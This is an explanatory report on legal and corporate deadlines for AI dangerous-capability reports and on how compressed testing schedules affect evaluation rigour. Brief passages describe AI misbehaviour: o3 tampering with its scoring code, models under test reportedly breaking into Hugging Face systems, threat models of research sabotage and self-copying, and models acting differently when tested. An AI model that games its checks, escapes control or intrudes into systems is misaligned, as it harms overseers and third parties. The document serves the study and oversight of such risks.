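# Deadlines for dangerous-capability reports and the quality of AI safety evaluations

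## What is a dangerous-capability report, and when is it due?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. The companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run these evaluations on major new models and publish the results and their conclusions in a capability report. Companies usually publish this report as a system card or model card, the European Union calls it a Model Report, and American state laws use the term "transparency report".

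Companies first published these reports voluntarily. California made them compulsory with SB 53, a September 2025 law, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Most of the rules set a release-day deadline, which means the company must publish the report before or when it releases the model. A lagged deadline would fall a set time after release, such as 30 days. A two-stage report is a compromise in which the company publishes a short report at release and a full one later. Some critics think release-day deadlines lead to rushed tests and thin reports. Judging that claim requires knowing how companies produce the reports and exactly what the rules require by each deadline.

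### What the tests look for

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere does not count.

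That last exclusion makes the testing harder. A model's ability to explain how a pathogen spreads is little evidence of a dangerous capability, because a textbook explains it too. The tester has to find out whether the model gives people something they would otherwise lack, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

Companies also set their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. No single test shows whether a model has reached either threshold, so developers choose smaller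 tasks they can score and use the scores to argue whether it has. Much of the disagreement over capability reports is about that argument rather than the scores.

### From a trained model to a published report

Going from a trained model to a published report takes roughly seven steps: choosing the tests, eliciting the model's capabilities, running the tests, interpreting the results, deciding what to do, writing, and outside review. The steps overlap, and some can be shortened far more than others.

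To choose tests, developers start with a threat model, a specific story of how the AI could contribute to a disaster. They can reuse most tests from one model to the next, so this step is often quick. It becomes slow when a new model scores near the top of an old test, because the test can no longer separate a fairly capable model from a very capable one, and specialists have to write harder tasks.

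Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. It matters because a model can score low either because it lacks the ability or because the tester has not found the way to bring it out. For example, if a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*N*, which is 5% for one attempt and about 92% for fifty. A tester who tries once will therefore probably record a failure on a task that an attacker would probably solve in fifty attempts, provided the attacker can recognise a correct answer.

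In an October 2024 review of the first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including "best-of-N" (sampling many answers and keeping the best) and prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It also said that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval it had set itself, and that its teams had used the delay to refine their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Because a company has an incentive to find a benefit in its own missed deadline, this is weak evidence about the quality of the evaluations, but decent evidence about how teams use extra time.

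Automated question sets and coding tasks run faster with more computers, but studies with human participants don't. Researchers must recruit people, give some of them the model and others only ordinary resources such as a search engine, wait while both groups work, and have experts grade the output.

The work of interpreting test results is easy to underrate. Someone has to read what the model did and work out whether it failed because it couldn't do the task, because it refused, because a software tool broke halfway through, or because it recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. Each explanation leads to a different conclusion, and several mean the test should be run again.

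Companies publish the most detail about their procedures for deciding, writing and review. Anthropic describes the sequence for its risk reports, which cover all of its relevant models at a given date and come out on a calendar schedule, not with each release. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. If there is a full external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of when it goes to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. The company describes external review as an experiment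 and requires it only in some cases, chiefly when a report covers extremely capable models and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need.

A company can spend money to speed up automated tests and, to some extent, drafting. It can do much less to speed up elicitation, human studies, interpretation and outside review, because these depend on a few specialists thinking about one particular model. Developers can save a lot of time by starting on unfinished versions of the model. But further training can change what the model can do, so some testing has to wait for the version that customers will get.

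### Signs of a rigorous evaluation

Evaluation rigour means both how well the tests would reveal a dangerous ability if it were there and how well the report lets outsiders check this. Nobody outside the company can directly observe how well the tests would reveal such an ability, but a reader of a capability report can look for signs.

- Elicitation effort: how many attempts the model got at each task, which tools it had, and whether the testers also worked with a version that does not refuse dangerous requests.
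- Coverage: which kinds of harm the tests address, and whether the company tested the model it released or an earlier version.
- Human baselines: a score of 60% on a virology test means little until the reader knows what virologists score, and what a novice with a search engine scores.
- Outside access: who tested the model from outside the company, for how long, with what restrictions, and whether they were free to publish what they found.
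- Time to interpret: the gap between the last test and the decision to release. Readers can work this out only if the report gives dates.
- Detail: sample sizes, margins of error, examples of failures, and a plain statement of what the company left out and why.

None of these proves rigour. A report's length, for example, doesn't show how good its tests were. But together they let readers compare reports, which any study of deadlines needs to do.

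SB 53 requires companies to summarize their risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps taken under their own safety frameworks. It does not require them to report elicitation, baselines or testing dates. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A report published on release day can meet all these requirements while giving little detail.

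### Three dates that people confuse

"Deadline" often refers to three separate dates: when a company must finish testing, when it must report to a regulator, and when it must report to the public. A government could set each date separately. For example, it could require a company to finish testing before release, report confidentially to an agency on release day, and publish a report a month later.

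Extending the deadline for publishing the report by 30 days does not in itself allow a company to release an untested model. But if no rule sets a deadline for testing, the publication deadline may be the only thing that forces the company to finish its tests before release, in which case extending it would matter a good deal. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Rule | Testing finished | Regulator told | Public told |
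|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No separate date, but the release-day report must summarise the results | Summaries on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Before or at release |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | Summaries on internal use every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to; critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Before or at release |
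| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | No separate date, but the pre-release report must summarise the risk assessments | Periodic summaries on internal use; incident reports | Before release; an independent audit follows every year |
| EU Code of Practice | Before the company decides to put the model on the market | Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes at once; updates every six months | Summaries "as necessary", with no date |
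| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No fixed date | No date | Risk report every 3 to 6 months; separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model; 30 days for certain internal models |
| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | No known date | Access for up to 30 days before release | Unknown, as the framework is unpublished |

#### The American states

SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. In AGORA's copy of the law, a company deploys a model when it lets anyone outside the company use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so a company can bring in external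 testers before the report is due.

Using a model inside the company doesn't count as deployment either, so a developer can use a new model for its own research for months before any public report is due. Until then, the law relies on the quarterly summaries, which developers send confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services and which are exempt from the state's public records act. A regulator may therefore know about a risk long before the public does.

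A new report is also due for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. The developer also sets the content of its testing in the framework, since California prescribes no particular test. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework, and summarise the assessments they carried out under it. The statute sets no testing date. Its closest requirement is that the framework cover how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

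New York's law repeats most of this word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The release-day deadline is the same as California's, but the laws differ in how companies deal with the state. A company that wants a schedule other than three months for its internal-use summaries needs the oversight office's agreement in New York, while in California it only has to set a reasonable schedule and communicate it in writing. The 72 hours for incident reports start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have reasonable grounds to believe so. Under the bill text, a company that fails to publish or send a required document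 faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which are small sums for companies of this size.

New York was still setting up its oversight system in the autumn. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office had just named its first full-time employee, a deputy director. Developers were to start registering in November, and enforcement was to begin in January.

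Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists both a report before deployment and an annual audit. The audit adds a later check by someone other than the developer.

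#### Europe

The European rules set out the dates most carefully. Developers can voluntarily sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. Under Commitment 4, a company decides whether to put a model on the market based on its own finding about whether the risks are acceptable, so it has to assess them before release. Under Commitment 7, it also has to create the Model Report before release.

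Measure 7.7 lets a signatory submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, about three weeks, if it immediately gives the AI Office an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The extra time is for completing the documentation, so the company must still be able to justify its decision to proceed when it submits the interim report. Measure 7.6 adds updates every six months, so the first version does not have to cover the model's whole life.

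Under the Code, signatories give the regulator the full Model Report around release, but they publish summarised versions only "as necessary", with no set date. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish a summary on release day and to send the state confidential material on internal use.

#### The federal government

US federal policy is closer to a testing window than a reporting deadline. An executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August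 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, one of several gaps Conner listed in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). While the framework stays secret, outsiders can hardly judge whether the window improves the tests.

#### The companies' own policies

Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases models, and it publishes risk reports every three to six months whether or not it has released anything. Each risk report describes the situation on a coverage date, which may be at most 30 days before publication. The report covers every model publicly deployed as of that date. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from high-stakes misalignment, where a model with wide access might sabotage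 its owners' work, or from automated research and development.

A calendar schedule can leave a long gap between a model's release and its first appearance in a risk report. If Anthropic released a model the day after a coverage date, published the report for that date 30 days later and then waited the full six months to publish the next one, the gap would be about seven months. The policy closes most of this gap by requiring separate analyses. Anthropic must produce one when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must produce another within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds above. This second rule is a true lagged deadline, which runs from the company's own determination rather than from the first day of use.

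The company revises these rules often. It replaced the whole policy in February 2026, introducing risk reports, and amended it four times by July, including changes in May to the rules on separate analyses. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is one of the documents produced under this schedule so far.

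OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been less specific about dates. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) commits the company to publishing test results and its reasons for release with major deployments. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) calls for a review of the safety case before an external launch once a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds. Neither version sets a number of days for a public report. This makes little difference for releases that fall under SB 53, because California requires both companies, as large frontier developers, to provide a report by release day.

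### Company accounts as a comparison

Public companies in the United States have had reporting deadlines for much longer. They file three main reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets: the 10-K, an annual report with audited accounts; the 10-Q, a shorter report after each of the first three quarters; and the 8-K, a notice to investors of a major event such as the departure of a chief executive. Researchers study these deadlines because the SEC shortened them on known dates. For the annual and quarterly reports, it shortened them for larger companies but left small ones on the old schedule, so researchers can compare the two groups. They can also often identify poor work, because a company that later finds a material error in its accounts has to publish a correction, called a restatement.

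## Why might a release-day deadline weaken safety testing, and what speaks for it?

About a month before California made release-day reports compulsory, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* (2025) that release day is the wrong time to ask for them. He granted that it is convenient, because companies already test new models and publish system cards then, and adding to an existing routine is easier than starting another. But he expected companies to do the added work badly, and he thought most of the danger would have begun before release.

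### The case against release day

Greenblatt argued that launches are already hurried and complicated, and that managers press people to finish any work holding up a launch on time, even if quality suffers. A reporting duty tied to release therefore tends to produce a rushed report. It also wastes safety researchers' time, because they have to do in a few days what they could have done more efficiently over several weeks. This is an argument from incentives, and Greenblatt gave no figures on how long any company had spent on its tests.

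Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewriting of its safety policy, described a related problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Safety-minded employees do much of the work that such policies create, and he worried that burdensome requirements would pull them away from more important things. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may also work hard to satisfy its wording while neglecting its purpose. Karnofsky was writing about demanding safety rules in general rather than release-day deadlines, so his account supports the point about wasted time better than the point about launches.

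Companies can also rush testing when no launch is due. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman quotes Anthropic's explanation that it dropped its three-month testing interval because the interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Greenblatt's preferred alternative to release-day reporting is a quarterly report, which would also be due every three months. A quarterly report takes less work than a quarterly round of tests, since it can reuse recent results. Still, Anthropic's experience suggests that people rush when they have too little time for the work, even if the deadline isn't tied to a launch.

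Some questions also stay open however much time the company has. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. An extra 30 days would probably help more with fixing broken tests and adding missing baselines than with settling a question like that.

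Greenblatt's other main argument is that most of the risk from AI probably comes from use inside the companies, which normally starts before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, describes how that could happen. Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees could secretly misuse the model. Or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Theft is particularly hard to undo, because a company can't withdraw a model from a thief as it can from its customers.

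AI models can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still undergoing safety tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". A report on release day would have come too late to warn anyone about that breach.

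But a report 30 days after release would have come even later. If the danger begins inside the company, that is a reason to test and report earlier, and it doesn't directly support a deadline after release. METR therefore recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities before they use a model widely in-house. It also still saw a role for testing before release, which can prevent harms such as criminals using a public model for hacking. A novice who wants help with a pathogen generally can't get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use, so most of the exposure to that kind of misuse starts on release day.

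Greenblatt considered making reports due when internal use begins but decided against it, at least until AI greatly speeds up AI research. He thought this deadline would make the rush even worse, that the start of internal use would become increasingly hard to define, and that companies would resist disclosing unreleased models. He proposed instead that companies report every quarter, or within a set period after each release, such as a month. The quarterly report could also cover an unreleased model if it were clearly more capable than the public ones and had been in use for some time. He thought a delay of a few months was probably acceptable for such models, partly because companies would not have to reveal their launch plans.

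A release-day deadline can also draw attention away from the risks of internal models. Greenblatt feared that people would come to treat a model as safe as long as it stayed in-house, even if they would acknowledge the risk when asked. If a company's internal model were far ahead of anything on sale, a rule that applied only at release would leave the public uninformed about the model that mattered most. California's confidential summaries on internal use solve only part of this problem.

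### When old results can stand in for new ones

Under Greenblatt's schedule, people will sometimes be using a model before its report appears, and until then the public has to judge it from results for an earlier model. Greenblatt accepted this on two conditions. Progress has to be slow and continuous enough that tests on one model are good evidence about the next. The company's safety measures also need a buffer, meaning they should be strong enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six.

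Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic's policy at the time already relied on a buffer of this kind. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, but the policy tied security upgrades to tests that were due only before release. This approach works if the tests trigger the upgrade while models are still some way short of dangerous, but it fails if one model is well below the threshold and the next is well above it. Greenblatt thought that if progress became much faster, for example because AI was doing much of the research, the buffer would stop being feasible and companies would have to report more often.

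Stein-Perlman had raised the same concern in 2024. He thought testing every six months was fine for the time being, but once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up, he would be uncomfortable with a company that relied on results up to six months old instead of testing the final model. He also recognized that testing every final model delays launches and gives companies a reason to hurry the tests.

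Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives some evidence on whether the conditions still hold. It described the situation on July 15, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), remarked that a gap of about a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic's report included an unreleased model, Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of whether models could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. These scores suggest that results for the earlier models would have understated the capabilities Anthropic had in-house, though they can't show whether the safety measures had a sufficient margin. Greenblatt's case for waiting looks weaker now than when he made it.

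### The case for release day

The most obvious advantage of requiring a report before release is that if testing finds something alarming, the company can fix the problem or hold the model back before any customer has it. But SB 53 doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a company can publish worrying results and launch the same day without breaking the law's reporting rule.

Companies are also unlikely to stop for long voluntarily. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would pause or significantly slow its development because of a voluntary policy like Anthropic's. In a companion post, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt says he thinks a company that failed to make a good safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) would very likely go ahead anyway. Both were discussing large sacrifices, however. Delaying a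 launch for a week to repair a safeguard is a much smaller one, and staff who want that delay have a better chance of getting it if a report is due before release.

Writing the report can expose problems. When Anthropic activated its stronger protections in 2025, it wrote a long account of them for its board and the public. Karnofsky worked on it and found that gathering the information in one place made it much easier for the company to see its biggest weaknesses. Later, when colleagues proposed changing a safeguard, people would object, "If we change this, we'll have to explain why". A company that writes its report before release learns about those weaknesses while it can still delay the launch. Reports written after release also prompt the objection about having to explain a change, as long as another report is always coming.

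A deadline that blocks a launch also makes engineers and managers with other priorities more likely to help with safety work, which often depends on them. Karnofsky credits the old Anthropic policy, which tied protections to a model's capabilities, with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That took cooperation from many departments, and he doubts it would have happened without a very similar policy.

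This supports using deadlines to force work through, but it may not support blocking launches. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that the company's leaders had publicly adopted the goal. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews are still strong incentives without any threat to stop development. He was defending a new policy that had dropped that threat, so he had reason to think it unnecessary. He also found that such deadlines work best when the target is ambitious and achievable. By that standard, a release-day report is a good target if the team has enough time to do the work properly, which six days does not provide.

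Attaching consequences to a finding gives people a reason to avoid it. Under Anthropic's old policy, concluding that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds could have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports the company's own view that this gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. A release-day report creates a milder version of this pressure, since bad news could delay the launch.

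Moving the report to a date after release wouldn't remove the pressure. By then the company has customers who depend on the model, and withdrawing it may cost more than a delay would have. The staff who write the report also know what the company has already told the public. If Anthropic starts using certain high-risk models in-house between reports, it requires a risk report to review that decision and discuss whether it still looks reasonable. This review is useful, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant deployment decisions, must also approve the report that reviews them.

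Publishing a report before release gives outsiders a chance to object before any harm is done. Supporters of release-day reports can cite this benefit, but the American rules often don't provide it, because California and New York let a company publish at the moment of release, and outsiders need time to read a long system card. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview while keeping the model from the general public and giving it to more than 50 partner organisations for defensive security work, according to *Inside Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Outsiders could therefore read about the model's hacking abilities before most people could use them. To provide this benefit reliably, a law would have to require publication some days before release.

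Finally, a company may neglect a report once the launch is over, because its engineers have moved on to the next model and nothing commercial depends on the report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges a similar failure, in which the company did not publish a discussion of risks that its own policy required. This is a single allegation about a voluntary policy, and a legal deadline with fines would be harder to ignore. Vague triggers make neglect easier. Greenblatt had suggested that some fuller reports might start only once AI sped up research by a given amount, and a reader replied that companies could delay them for a long time by arguing about how to measure the speedup. Companies would have much less room to dispute a deadline of thirty days after release.

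A report can arrive on schedule and still offer too little evidence. Anthropic had no launch deadline for its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026), which reviewed the part on automated research, would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion in May because more evidence had come in since the release of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The later date helped by letting METR see how the model had performed in the world.

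### A worked example

The disagreement is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a new model has ten serious flaws, and testing finds an average of 10(1 − e^(−*t*/20)) of them in *t* days. Each undiscovered flaw has about a 5% chance of being found on any given day of testing, so progress slows as fewer remain. Release is ten days away. Writing the report takes four days, and the same people do the testing and the writing.

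If the report is due on release day, the team can test for six days and then has to write the report. The team finds about 2.6 flaws before release, from 10(1 − e^(−0.3)).

If the report is due 30 days after release, the team can test for all ten days before release and finds 3.9 flaws in that time. It can then test for another 26 days before it has to start writing, which brings the total to 8.3 flaws. Critics of release-day deadlines hope for this result.

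But the later deadline also lets the company postpone testing. If it tests for only two days before release and spends the other eight on something else, it finds 1.0 flaw before release and 7.5 by the deadline. Its report is still far fuller than one due on release day would be, but customers get a model with nine undiscovered flaws instead of about seven under the release-day rule.

| Rule and behaviour (invented numbers) | Testing before release | Found before release | Found 26 days after release |
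|---|---|---|---|
| Release-day report, testing then stops | 6 days | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Release-day report, testing continues | 6 days | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Report 30 days later, full testing first | 10 days | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| Report 30 days later, little testing first | 2 days | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Short report at release, full one 30 days later | 9 days | 3.6 | 8.3 |

With the later deadline, the company finds more flaws before launch than with the release-day deadline if it tests for more than six of its ten days, and fewer if it tests for less than six. Most of the gain after launch comes from continuing to test, which a company can do under any deadline. In the second row, the release-day company keeps testing and finds 8.0 flaws, nearly as many as with the later deadline. A two-stage report, with a short first version that takes one day to write, gets most of the benefit both before and after launch.

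If other staff could write the report while the testers kept working, less testing time would be lost than the example suggests. The example also treats all flaws as equally hard to find and ignores the time needed to fix them. None of this changes the main result that a later report helps before release only if something else makes the company test first.

Europe's Code of Practice imposes such a duty on the companies that sign it. They also have to set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The companies choose the criteria themselves, but they can't quietly loosen them just before a launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the Code's guidance that at least 20 business days suit most risks and evaluation methods. If the days in the example are working days, 20 days of testing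 would find 6.3 flaws before release, far more than in any row of the table, but the company would have to delay its launch by at least ten days.

Anthropic proposed a lighter version for American law in July 2025. A company would have to confirm before deployment that it had implemented its safety framework, and publish its system card at the time of deployment. Under such a rule, lawmakers could move the publication date and the confirmation would remain as a check on testing. A company's own promise is a weaker substitute. As one critic wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a company has not really committed to stopping if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

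### A deadline the company can move

The example holds the release date fixed, but in reality the company chooses it. A business preparing its annual accounts, by contrast, can't move a December 31 year-end into January just because this year's accounts are difficult, and its annual report is due a set number of days later whether or not the work is ready. A release-day deadline only requires the company to finish the report before it launches, so if the work needs four more days, the company can launch four days later. In the example, the team would then have ten days of testing and find 3.9 flaws before release, as many as it could find at best under the lagged deadline.

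Release dates do move. In June 2026, OpenAI presented the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models to the US government, then delayed the full public launch at the government's request (Reuters, *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*, 2026). OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the administration had approved (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). The pressure came from a government that had seen the evidence privately, and no public report was involved.

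A release-day deadline shortens testing only when delay would hurt the company, as it often would. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Even a short delay can matter if a competitor is about to launch or customers expect the model on a certain day. In the example, a seventh day of testing finds about 0.36 of a flaw. A company will wait that extra day if it thinks that result is worth more than a day's sales and a day of its lead.

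Under a release-day deadline, a company that cares little about what its tests find will keep its launch date and shorten the tests. Unfortunately, the same company is also likely to test for two days instead of ten if the deadline is later. A more careful company would probably test well under either rule, and the later deadline would mainly let it write a better report and launch a few days sooner.

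A company that can move the release date can also avoid the report altogether by keeping its strongest model for its own researchers. Strict requirements at release could even encourage this by making in-house use of a powerful model more attractive than selling it. A quarterly deadline applies whether or not the company releases anything, provided that the rule covers internal models.

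## Has pressure to release cut the time for AI safety testing?

AI companies have launched major models after a week or two of safety testing, and sometimes less. The best-documented cases are at OpenAI, whose staff have described them to reporters. Most happened before any American law required a report at release, so a legal deadline can't have shortened the testing in those cases.

### GPT-4o and o1

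GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date chosen by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three anonymous sources.

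A member of OpenAI's preparedness team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had spent the weeks before on dry runs and had booked human evaluators in several cities so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. It planned to launch an earlier version it had already tested if the results were alarming. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

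A week of testing is better than it sounds because it followed weeks of preparation. The time to interpret the results is more worrying, because the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

Seven months later, OpenAI released its o1 model with a system card. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, pointed out that o1 often scored worse in the card than o1-preview, the version it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which was worse at following instructions. He said that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards. He also said that the tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to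 measure exactly what it can do.

That defence only works if the released model is about as capable as the one OpenAI tested, and Roon himself said it was better. The outside tests of o1 had a different problem. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model hadn't used its tools correctly. METR had already improved the scores a lot by adapting its software to the model, and it expected more work to improve them further.

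### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its newest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had received six months of testing, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources blamed the shorter testing on competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. One GPT-4 tester said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

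The newspaper's sources also said that OpenAI was skipping some of its most demanding tests. The company had promised to fine-tune models (train them further on specialised data) to find out how much help a determined attacker could get from them in areas such as biology. It had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, for example, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

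OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation addresses only part of the complaint, since it helps little with fine-tuning, human studies or interpretation. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, but o1 shows that a checkpoint can differ from the final model in important ways.

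The fall from six months to days is probably somewhat exaggerated. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 seven months before its launch, but it didn't disclose how long each of them could use the model. METR had more than a few days with o3. Its work "spanned 15 days", according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, while METR put it at three weeks. The two figures match if OpenAI was counting working days. That was long enough for METR to catch o3 cheating on one programming task by tampering with its scoring code in 5 of 24 runs.

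In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that spends more computing power on each answer, without publishing separate safety results. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that if the company had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ, it should have said so. Two months later OpenAI gave that explanation for a similar product, writing in the GPT-5 system card that the "pro" setting runs the same model with more computation in parallel, so results for the standard setting were strong proxies. This is reasonable only if testers had given the standard model many attempts at each task rather than one or two.

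### How long outside testers get

Testing by outside evaluators is better documented than testing by company staff, because the evaluators or the developers often publish the dates. The table draws on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which its author compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. The table covers only releases for which someone disclosed the testing time, and companies may have given more or less time for other releases.

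| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before launch |
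| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

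All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that Europe's Code of Practice recommends for most evaluations. METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before the launch, comes closest. Google has been less specific, writing that outside groups had "a number of weeks" with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024.

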